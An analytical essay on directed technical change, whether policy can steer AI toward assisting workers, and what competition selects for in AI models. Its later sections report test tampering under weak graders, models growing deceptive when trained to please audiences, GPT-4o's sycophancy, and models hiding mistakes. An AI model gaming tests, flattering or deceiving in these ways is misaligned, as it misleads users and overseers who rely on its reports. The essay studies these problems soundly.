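How far the price of AI agents falls depends partly on how many engineers work on them rather than on better tools. Companies divide engineers between the two based largely on how much they expect each to earn. Directed technical change is the economic theory of how prices, market size and policy determine which kinds of invention firms pursue. If it applies to AI, governments could change what companies invent by changing which inventions are profitable, without banning any.

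### What makes one kind of invention pay better

The British economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, people look for inventions that use less of it, so high wages should lead to labour-saving machines. The economist Wilfred Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to lower its total costs, and a pound saved on materials is worth as much as a pound saved on wages, so Hicks hadn't explained why inventors would aim at wages in particular.

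Daron Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, supplied a reason by looking at the people who sell inventions. Suppose they can make tools for graduates or tools for other workers. Let P be the price of the goods that graduates make, divided by the price of the goods that other workers make. Let S be the number of graduates divided by the number of other workers. The profit from a new tool for graduates, relative to the profit from a new tool for the others, is then:

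relative profit = P^(1/β) × S

Here β (beta) is the share of each good's price that goes to workers rather than toolmakers. P^(1/β) is the price effect, meaning that a tool is worth more if it helps make something expensive. S is the market-size effect, meaning that a tool earns more if more people can use it.

When one group of workers grows, these effects pull in opposite directions. Twice as many graduates means twice as many users for their tools, but it also means more of the goods they make, which lowers the price. The balance depends on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers use one group in place of the other. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in graduates' relative wage leads employers to cut their relative numbers by 2%. Until new inventions arrive, doubling the relative number of graduates has these results:

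| σ | Price effect | Market-size effect | Relative profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.25 | × 2 | × 0.5 |
| 1 | × 0.5 | × 2 | unchanged |
| 2 | × 0.71 | × 2 | × 1.41 |

Inventors design for the larger group of workers when employers can easily swap the two groups, and for the scarcer group when they can't. When demand changes instead of supply, the effects of price and market size reinforce each other. If a government pays part of the cost of software that assists nurses, the software's makers can charge more and sell more copies.

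Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) adapted the model to climate policy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. They also assumed that research builds on earlier research of the same kind, so a clean technology that starts behind attracts little research and stays behind. If clean and dirty technologies are close enough substitutes, a temporary tax and subsidy can let the clean one catch up. After that, companies keep improving it because doing so is profitable.

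In both models, inventions make inputs more productive, whereas automation lets a machine take over a worker's task. Acemoglu dealt with that case in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010). Scarce labour encourages inventions that reduce the value of an extra worker to a firm and discourages those that increase it. A payroll tax, or anything else that makes people more expensive to employ, can therefore push inventors from assisting workers towards replacing them.

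### What inventors did when prices changed

*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) compared energy prices with American patents from 1970 to 1994 for technologies such as solar cells and the recovery of waste heat. A 10% rise in energy prices eventually raised these technologies' share of patents by about 3.5%. More than half of that increase came within five years.

The usual evidence that market size affects innovation comes from medicines. The finding that larger markets attract more new drugs is well supported, but estimates of how many more vary widely. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the ageing of the American baby boomers, which enlarged the market for some kinds of drug and shrank it for others for reasons unrelated to science. They found that a 1% larger market attracted roughly 4–6% more new drugs. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical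 Innovation* (2015), Dubois and colleagues looked at several countries and found an increase of only about 0.23% for the same growth in market size.

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied car patents in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*. Companies sold in different countries with different fuel taxes, so some faced bigger rises in fuel prices than others. Where fuel cost 10% more, companies took out about 10% more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and about 6% fewer on combustion engines. Companies also tended to continue with whichever kind they had worked on before.

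The study closest to the AI question is *Induced Automation* (2021), by Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues. They identified patents for automating machinery and estimated the wages that each inventing firm's customers had to pay. A 1% rise in those wages led to 2–5% more automation patents, but had no such effect on other machinery patents. Germany's labour market reforms of the early 2000s, which were meant to reduce unemployment, made workers cheaper to employ. They also changed what engineers in other countries worked on, as foreign firms that sold a lot of machinery in Germany then produced fewer automation inventions than those that sold little there.

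These studies are strong evidence against the idea that incentives are fixed, but they don't show that a government can stop a hugely profitable line of invention. Car makers facing expensive fuel kept improving combustion engines, though less than before. Suppose they had been filing ten combustion patents for every clean one, and that the same percentage responses to fuel prices held at any price. Fuel prices would then have to more than quadruple for the two numbers to be equal. A smaller rise would be enough as clean research gradually built up, but only if governments kept prices high for long enough.

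### Why people become the bottleneck

Barnett and colleagues think the advantage of full automation is too large for incentives of this kind to overcome. One reason, illustrated by their room-cleaning example, is that the number of people limits how much work gets done. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gives other reasons in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI, such as a route planner, answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers, while an agent AI takes actions itself.

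Branwen's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about the speed of computers. If people account for a fraction h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. If a trading program spends half its time waiting for a person, better software can at most double its speed.

The law also implies that as AI improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the total time. Suppose software takes five hours to assess a loan and a clerk takes one hour to approve it. Removing the clerk would shorten the process from six hours to five. If the software took only a minute, removing the clerk would shorten it from 61 minutes to one. A bank might then automate the approval even if the software made more mistakes than the clerk.

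Branwen's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. Human help was valuable for about a decade and then became a handicap. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Then players left most of the game to the computer and chose among the moves it suggested. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, and people now mostly prepare the computer's openings.

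Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an AI that can act can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so in principle it should never do worse. But this argument is only about ability, and buyers also care about mistakes. An agent that acts on a mistake may cost its owner far more than a tool whose user notices it. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will persist.

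Chess is an unusually favourable case for his argument. The rules are exact, games are easy to repeat, and nobody disputes who won, so everyone could see when human help stopped being useful. It is much harder to measure whether a social worker improves on an AI's decision about a child, so employers might keep people in such jobs for longer than they need to, or remove them too early.

Work at Anthropic now looks much like Branwen's prediction. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came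 from agents waiting for a person.

Output per employee also rose, so for now each person's attention is worth more than before. But Acemoglu's price effect suggests that this may not last. If attention is the scarcest input, the most profitable invention is one that saves it, so AI's success as an assistant makes it more profitable to replace the people it assists. Employees have already started building tools to monitor agents for them.

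### The case for steering

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) makes the best-known case against developing AI to replace workers. Alan Turing's test was whether a machine could imitate a person, and Brynjolfsson argues that researchers, businesses and governments all have excessive incentives to build machines that can. Workers whom a machine can replace lose income and bargaining power, and then perhaps the political power to demand a share of the gains. They would be trapped because they could no longer change an arrangement that harms them.

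Brynjolfsson also thought that assistance had more to offer. If machines had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks could have had clay pots and tunics without working, but they would still have had no antibiotics or aeroplanes. Most of the gain since then has come from people doing new things. This argument is strong for machines that only repeat existing jobs but weaker for AI that can do research, because such AI could also help to invent new things.

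In *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) ask the narrower question of whether companies automate too much even by the standard of total output. Automation takes work away from people, but it can also make goods cheaper, which leaves customers with more money to spend on things that other people make. How much this helps depends on how much money the machine saves. If a receptionist costs a firm £30,000 a year, a phone system that does the job for £29,000 frees only £1,000 for lower prices or other spending, while one that does it for £3,000 frees £27,000. Acemoglu and Restrepo call inventions like the first "so-so technologies". They would prefer more research on AI that creates new tasks for people, for example by helping teachers adapt lessons to each pupil.

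Klinova's *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity* summarises Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that in the four decades after the Second World War, new paid tasks for Americans kept pace with the tasks that machines took over. In the following three decades, automation was faster and new tasks appeared more slowly. This change suggests that the balance between the two isn't fixed, but it doesn't show how much of the change policy could reverse.

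In *Steering Technological Progress* (2025), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz accept that if redistribution cost nothing, companies could invent whatever raises output most and the proceeds could then be shared. Their case for steering depends on redistribution being costly or incomplete. For example, suppose invention A adds £100 to national income, but wages fall by £60 and owners gain £160. Invention B adds only £50, of which workers get £30 and owners £20. With costless transfers, A is the better choice, because the government can move £90 from owners to workers, leaving workers £30 better off, as under B, and owners £70 better off. If half of the money is lost in the transfer, delivering £90 costs the owners £180, more than they gained. B becomes the better choice once the loss exceeds about 36%, because owners would then keep less than the £20 they get from B.

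The loss could include money that AI's owners are powerful enough to avoid paying. People's views of steering therefore depend a good deal on whether they trust future governments to tax those owners. Korinek and Stiglitz add that if labour eventually loses most of its economic value, steering should focus less on making workers productive and more on directly improving human well-being, so they are not committed to keeping people in work for ever.

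### Could assistants outcompete agents?

Drago goes further and argues that AI that assists workers might outcompete AI that replaces them. He thinks harmful technologies create "countermarkets", in which people pay for protection from them. As companies automate jobs, he expects many workers to want tools that keep them employable. Makers of these tools would have more customers than makers of agents for large companies, and could release new versions faster, so they would learn faster.

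He takes renewable energy as his model. Governments and investors supported solar power while it was too expensive to compete, production grew, and costs fell with experience. This fits the theory of Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues well, since solar electricity is a close substitute for electricity from coal. It also counters the claim that a profitable technology leaves no room for alternatives, because solar power grew even though coal was very profitable.

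But the comparison has a serious weakness. Solar panels and coal-fired power stations share little technology, so money spent on panels did not improve coal power. AI assistants and AI agents run on the same models. A lab can spend what it earns from assistants on a model that makes a better agent, and users' corrections to an assistant may help train its successor. Klinova points out that workers who use "assistive" AI may be training their own replacement, sometimes without knowing it. A subsidy for assistants could therefore speed up automation.

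The customers also differ from those in Drago's account. A worker may want a tool that keeps her employed, but her employer decides whether to employ her. If an agent does the same work for a tenth of the price, then to compete she would have to accept a tenth of her pay or produce ten times as much with the tool. Drago concedes that demand for assistance is strongest while ordinary people still have money to spend, and could collapse after mass automation, so he wants people to invest now.

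One of Drago's own proposals shows how hard it is to separate AI that assists workers from AI that replaces them. His start-up, Workshop Labs, is building AI models that learn one person's knowledge and work only for that person, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, as Barnett and colleagues have in theirs. If such a model does the work by itself, it has automated the job, but the former worker owns the model and collects the income. That ownership could solve much of the problem that worries Brynjolfsson without contradicting the forecast of full automation. Drago also suggests cheap models that small groups can run on their own computers, and powerful systems for narrow problems such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

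### Taxing workers more than machines

Governments already influence the choice between people and machines, often unintentionally. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25%, but equipment and software at only about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. They calculated that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%. Klinova adds other influences, such as low interest rates, which make machines cheaper to finance, and limits on immigration, which make workers scarcer.

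Suppose a worker does a job for £100 and the tax on labour is 28%, so the employer pays £128. If the tax on AI is 5%, the employer saves money by switching to AI that does the same job for less than about £122 before tax. At a price between £100 and £122, AI uses more resources than the worker but is cheaper for the employer. With equal taxes, the employer would not switch until the price fell below £100.

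How long that reform would delay the switch depends on how fast AI gets cheaper. Falling from £122 to £100 takes nearly four years if the price drops by 5% a year, but less than four months if it halves every year. Once AI does the job for £10, keeping the worker competitive would require abolishing the tax on wages and taxing the AI at 900%. Tax reform is therefore most effective against so-so automation, where the machine is barely better than the person, and least effective in the case Barnett and colleagues have in mind, where the machine is overwhelmingly better.

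Equal taxes have the advantage that nobody needs to decide which AI products assist workers. A special tax or subsidy would require a definition of such products, which Klinova explains is difficult to write. The same self-driving technology can replace a driver on an ordinary road or take people through places too dangerous for any driver. A product may destroy jobs at the company that buys it and create them at its suppliers. Companies can also call almost anything "human-augmenting", including software that monitors workers so that managers can make them work faster. Klinova proposes that companies publish measurements of their effect on the demand for labour, along with independent surveys of the workers who use their products.

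Unlike moderate taxes, laws can require a person's involvement whatever the difference in price. A rule that a doctor must approve each prescription keeps a doctor involved even if AI costs a thousandth as much, but it doesn't guarantee that the doctor has time to think about each one. Amdahl's law applies here too, so the faster the AI works, the more the hospital gains by having the doctor approve prescriptions without reading them.

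### What people use AI for now

Anthropic has published the shares of automated and augmented conversations with Claude since early 2025. It counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmented if the user learns from Claude, asks it to check something or develops the work with it step by step. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) reports that 56% of conversations on Claude.ai, its service for individual users, were augmented in January 2025 and 41% were automated. Automation was slightly ahead by August, at 49% to 47%, but augmentation led again by November, at 52% to 45%. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that augmentation reached 53% in February 2026.

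Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, by contrast, Anthropic found in September 2025 that 77% of use was automated. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how the workflows were classified. Over the same period, programming moved from ordinary chats to Claude Code, where the AI writes and runs code with much less supervision. That shift can raise the augmented share of chats even while people delegate more work overall.

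*Learning curves* has one finding in favour of AI that assists workers. People who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely to work through a task with it and less likely to hand the task over, and their conversations succeeded more often. Anthropic had expected experienced users to automate more. These users may have been more technical from the start, though the difference in success remained when Anthropic compared people doing the same tasks.

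Anthropic (2026) found that the product affects how much people delegate. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, whereas the median Claude Code session that did so contained one human request. People also gave the AI more autonomy in Claude Code when both products used the same class of model. A company can therefore steer how AI is used by designing products that encourage people to take part in the work or hand it over, without waiting for a different kind of AI.

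None of these percentages measures how much work people have lost. A one-line question and several hours of programming can each count as one conversation. A translator who hands every first draft to Claude is automating a task, but she may keep her job and earn more.

Employment figures have the opposite problem, because they show what happened to jobs but not how AI was involved. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarters since 2009 that it compared with the same quarter a year earlier, only the last eight showed a fall. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment followed other office work until the launch of ChatGPT, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. Of the call-centre workers in these countries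 who moved on, only 10.8% reached better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half went to other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

Assistance alone could have caused this fall, even though it looks like replacement. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14% on average. If the number of calls stays the same, a company with such an assistant needs 12% fewer workers, more than twice the fall that Revelio Labs found.

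It can also create jobs if lower costs bring in more business. The outsourcing industry in the Philippines employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI helps with language. Some of the Philippine jobs may therefore have moved from richer countries, where Revelio Labs saw the decline begin.

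### Is assistance only a stage?

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to assist people only until it can do the work without them, as happened in chess. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 can't refute that, since they expected assistance to come first, but it doesn't establish that this stage is nearly over either. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies described few layoffs but less hiring, and the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs around it.

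Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the American economy of 2030 under different assumptions about how capable and widespread AI becomes. In scenarios with growth of up to about twice the normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages are flat or rising. In the fastest scenarios, knowledge workers' pay and job prospects get worse even though the country becomes far richer. The model shows under what conditions assistance would stop protecting workers, but it doesn't predict whether those conditions will occur.

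AI will probably assist workers only for a time before replacing them in work that firms can easily check, such as much of programming and data entry. Assistance could last much longer where customers want a person, as in teaching small children, or where the law holds a person responsible. For work between these two kinds, taxes and product design can prolong assistance, and the extra years may matter a great deal to people who would otherwise lose their income before governments found another way to provide one.

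Companies may also shorten the stage unintentionally. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, while its managers look increasingly for judgement and autonomy. People usually develop judgement by doing junior work. If many companies hire this way, experienced supervisors will become scarcer and more expensive in a decade or so, and an AI that can replace them will be worth more.

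## What does competition select for in today's AI models?

An employer who wants AI that can replace a supervisor usually can't train it herself and can only choose whether to buy it. Her money affects the model only after several other people have turned her wishes into something a computer can score. Along the way, selection happens at three levels: among firms, among models and within training.

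Firms compete for revenue and investment, and a firm that runs out of both closes or sells itself to a rival. Models compete for users and for high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and buyers use to compare them. A model can lose and disappear within months while its maker prospers. During training, the different responses that a model could give to the same request compete with each other. In reinforcement learning, a program gives each of the model's attempts at a task a score, called the reward signal, and high-scoring responses become more likely.

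Gradient descent literally happens only in training, where engineers define the landscape by choosing what to reward. They can change the reward signal, unlike the price of wheat, which nobody chooses. So the autonomy thesis can hold for the character of AI models only if competition leaves engineers little choice about what to reward.

### How demand for coding agents reached Google's models

Coding shows how customers' preferences become a training target. By August 2026, coding was one of the most lucrative uses of AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Many businesses had adopted Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and people in the industry generally thought Google's coding agents were worse. To win those customers, Google needed to train its models on better coding tasks.

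Labs get such tasks from training environments, the simulated workplaces that Mechanize builds. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, each one contains a prompt that sets the task, a working codebase, and a grader that decides whether the agent did the job. Each task takes one Mechanize engineer about a week to build, and most of that time goes into making the grader fair, consistent and hard for a model to cheat. The grader's decision feeds the reward signal, so the engineer's idea of a job well done determines how the model changes.

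In early August, Business Insider reported that Google was in talks to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff and license its technology non-exclusively. Four people familiar with the talks put the value at more than $1.5 billion. The Next Web points out that this figure was for the whole arrangement, which could include licence fees, salaries and payments to investors, and was not a price for the company. Earlier in the year, Mechanize had raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation.

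Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese news item based on another Business Insider report. Besiroglu had been working at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten engineers had reportedly moved there too. IT之家 repeats the $1.5 billion figure from the talks but doesn't give a final one. Mechanize continues to operate under a different chief executive.

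Other investors and companies were spending on the same thing. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported one acquisition in July. In October, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, was among the backers of another start-up building simulated jobs.

This gives the autonomy thesis some support. Several companies build training environments, so if one refused, labs could buy from the others. But if Google paid anything close to the sum under discussion, Mechanize's skills must have been hard to replace quickly. Mechanize's founders think technology follows its own course, so it is also a little odd that their business is deciding, one task at a time, what models will learn.

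Training reflects only part of what customers want. Mechanize started with software because code can be graded. A customer may want a program that her colleagues will still understand in five years, but it is much easier to write a grader that checks whether the program passes its tests today. Developers will therefore tend to automate work later if it is hard to score, however much people would pay to automate it.

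Training with a weak grader can also make a model cheat. Suppose a model passes 40% of the time when it tries to fix a bug and 80% of the time when it tampers with the test. At first, it tampers in only 1% of its attempts. If engineers train it only on passing attempts, and it learns to produce each kind of attempt in proportion to its share of those passes, the ratio of tampering to real attempts doubles each round. After seven rounds, the model tampers in 56% of its attempts. This is the arithmetic of the replicator equation, applied to ways of responding instead of designs, and it explains why Mechanize's engineers spend most of their week on the grader.

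### Learning to please an audience

Competition can also produce traits that no customer or engineer asked for. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by training two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each item, and twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, commented on them and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

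El and Zou then matched each trained model against its original version on new items, and used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to look for deception. These are the results with text feedback:

| Task | Model | Contests won by the trained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
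| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

In most cases, the trained models won and deceived more often, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing in Pakistan raised the death toll from "at least 78" to 80. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour increased in both models.

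The paper's headline figures, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, come from different training methods, so pairing them makes the tradeoff between sales and honesty look worse than it was. The method that produced the sales increase raised Llama's rate of misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. The largest increase, 189% for Qwen's disinformation on social media, was from about 17 posts in every 1,024 to about 49. That would still matter a great deal to a company that publishes millions of posts.

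Two results don't fit a simple trade-off between success and honesty. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but sold hardly any better, so the deception may be partly a side effect of training and not something the audience favoured. Llama did better on social media while spreading less disinformation.

Real people gave similar verdicts to the simulated ones. They preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 pairs (56%). But nobody in either test received the product. A customer who finds that the case contains no silicone can return it and leave a bad review. A model trained on returns as well as first impressions might behave differently. The experiment is therefore better evidence about markets where buyers can't check what they were told, such as elections, than about markets where they soon find out.

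### The flattering version of ChatGPT

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

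A modest change in the reward weights can reverse what a model learns. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the reward and popularity for 20%, the frank reply wins by 0.82 to 0.74. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.78 to 0.74, even though the engineers still gave accuracy more weight and none of them asked for flattery.

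The flattering model then did well in the competition among models. The small group of users who tried it before its release seemed to like it, and it scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured flattery. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released the update, finishing the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began to restore the old version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would in future give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

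Users' approval favoured flattery twice, once in training and once in the trial. People at OpenAI reversed the result within days, without waiting for customers to leave. The case is good evidence that optimising for what people like can produce something they would be better off without, but it gives little reason to think a company has to keep the result. It was an easy case because the flattery was so obvious.

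### Tests that reward guessing

Benchmarks favour a less conspicuous fault. Language models sometimes make up plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

Competition doesn't cause all of this. A model first learns from a huge collection of text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to errors even if everything in the text is true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage.

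Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks discourage this. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always better than saying "I don't know".

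Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets four of the 40 right and scores 64. The second model ranks higher, although it gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A wrong answer then costs t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is:

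p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so a model does best by answering only when it is more confident than the target. With a target of 75%, a model loses three points for each mistake. The honest model in the example still scores 60, but the guesser's score falls from 64 to −44. Whoever runs the benchmark has reversed the ranking by changing one rule, with no change in what the models know or in the demand for AI.

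Getting everyone to adopt that rule would be harder. A lab that trains its model to admit ignorance will fall in the existing rankings, and it gains little from one new test of honesty if buyers look at nine others. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the organisers of established benchmarks to change their scoring, so that no lab has to fall in the rankings by acting alone.

### Buyers who care about mistakes

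Buyers look beyond benchmark scores because many of them pay for a model's mistakes. Suppose one agent processes invoices for 50p each and gets 4% wrong, while another charges £1.50 and gets 1% wrong. If each mistake costs the buyer £50 to sort out, the full cost per invoice averages £2.50 for the cheaper agent and £2 for the more accurate one. A buyer who keeps track of mistakes will choose the more accurate agent. But if the mistakes fall on suppliers who never complain, the buyer will choose the cheaper one. Competition therefore favours reliability where buyers notice errors and bear the cost.

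Labs are buyers too, and they pay for graders that are hard to cheat because an agent that tampers with its tests is of little use to a software company. Some labs have also delayed releases for safety reasons, though they can lose customers by waiting.

Tests by the firm Artificial Analysis show that leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. If competition were pushing every model toward the same behavior, the leading ones should have become alike in this respect.

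A model can apparently stay among the leaders whether it guesses rarely or often, so competition seems to select only weakly for this trait. Competition may have forced all the leading labs to build capable agents while leaving each lab to decide how reliably its agent would signal uncertainty instead of guessing. The difference could also be temporary, if buyers haven't yet learned to compare models by how often they guess.

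Competition can also weaken once a company dominates its market. *To Better Forecast AI* (O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues, 2024) describes how large internet platforms began by serving their users and later changed their algorithms to earn more from them. O'Reilly and colleagues found that the most-clicked advertised products on Amazon were on average 17% more expensive than the best ordinary results and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. Amazon disputes their conclusions and says the data were limited. If the conclusions are right, customers kept clicking at the top of the page out of habit after the best products had moved further down. People who rely on one AI assistant for everything might be just as slow to notice that its advice had got worse. O'Reilly and colleagues think this kind of risk is predictable because it follows from how a company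 makes money, and they recommend that governments require companies to disclose how they do so.

### Does natural selection favour selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, takes the idea of selection much further in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that evolution will shape AI as it has shaped living things, and that it will tend to favour selfish systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans, whether or not the AIs intend this. By this definition, an AI behaves selfishly when it helps engineers build more intelligent successors that people find harder to understand, even if it is only following instructions.

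The argument relies on three conditions for natural selection, which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others.

AI models clearly vary, as their guessing rates show, although only a few companies make the leading ones and the millions of running copies of a model are identical. Some models spread much faster than others. The doubtful condition is that new models resemble older ones. Traits do carry over, because developers reuse data, code and methods between models and sometimes train a new model on an older one's answers. But developers can also inspect a model and remove a trait they dislike, which a gazelle can't do with its offspring. OpenAI did something close to this when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o.

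An equation by the geneticist George Price separates these two influences. In simplified form:

change in the average trait = effect of selection + average change between parent and offspring

Suppose two models each have half the market. The first guesses on 10% of the questions it can't answer and the second on 50%, for an average of 30%. Customers like confident answers, so the second model's share grows to 60%, which raises the average to 34%. Now suppose both developers train their next versions to guess less, and each rate falls by 10 percentage points. The average drops to 24%. Selection has favoured guessing throughout, but guessing is less common than at the start because training reduced it by more than selection increased it.

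So AI lineages meet Lewontin's conditions, but that isn't enough to make AI selfish. Selection favours whatever spreads, and at present models spread mainly because people choose them. In this respect they are more like dogs than wolves. Breeders have made dogs friendly and obedient, but they have also given some breeds flat faces, which unintentionally made it hard for them to breathe. Hendrycks must also assume that traits which reduce people's control usually help a model to spread. This is plausible for automation itself, since a business that removes people from a process to save money also gives up some control over it. It is much less plausible for open disobedience, because customers would notice and stop paying.

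Developers' ability to counteract selection depends on what they can measure. Users made GPT-4o's flattery obvious within two days. But a model that had learned to hide its mistakes would get good ratings and pass its tests, so its developers might unknowingly keep the trait in later versions.

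## Have societies given up technologies that offered an advantage?

Governments can stop a technology only if they can detect it, much as developers can remove a bad trait from a model only if they can detect it. Barnett and colleagues think that even detection wouldn't be enough if a technology offered quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. They cite a few historical cases, some of which fit the argument much better than others.

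### The cases Mechanize cites

The printing press is a poor example of a technology that societies tried to give up. Barnett and colleagues write that Catholic monarchies tried to limit printing through licensing and censorship but failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. Those monarchs wanted printing and employed printers themselves, so they were trying to control how people used the press. Their censorship also had mixed results. Protestant books spread through much of France and the Netherlands despite it, but Protestantism hardly took hold in Spain or Italy, where the Inquisition policed books closely.

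The Ottoman Empire, a great military power, came closer to refusing the press and largely did without printing for more than two centuries. Jewish printers worked in Constantinople from the 1490s, but nobody there printed books in Arabic script for Muslim readers until the 1720s. Historians disagree about whether the sultans forbade it or readers preferred manuscripts.

Britain's ban on exporting machinery is a better example of failure. It began well before the early nineteenth century, the date Barnett and colleagues give. Parliament made it illegal to recruit skilled workers to go abroad in 1719 and to export some textile tools in 1750. But people could carry designs in their heads. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Richard Arkwright had patented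 that kind of machine about twenty years earlier, in 1769.

The Clipper Chip failed faster. The American government announced it in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while government agencies kept copies of the keys. Hardly anyone bought it, a researcher published a flaw in it in 1994, and the government had given up on it by 1996. Limits on exporting strong encryption lasted until about 2000. Barnett and colleagues say the government prosecuted developers, but in the best-known case it investigated Phil Zimmermann, the author of the encryption program PGP, for three years and never charged him.

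Britain tried to keep spinning machines from other countries while using them at home, and the United States did the same with strong encryption. These cases show how hard it is to preserve a monopoly, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a society can do without a useful technology.

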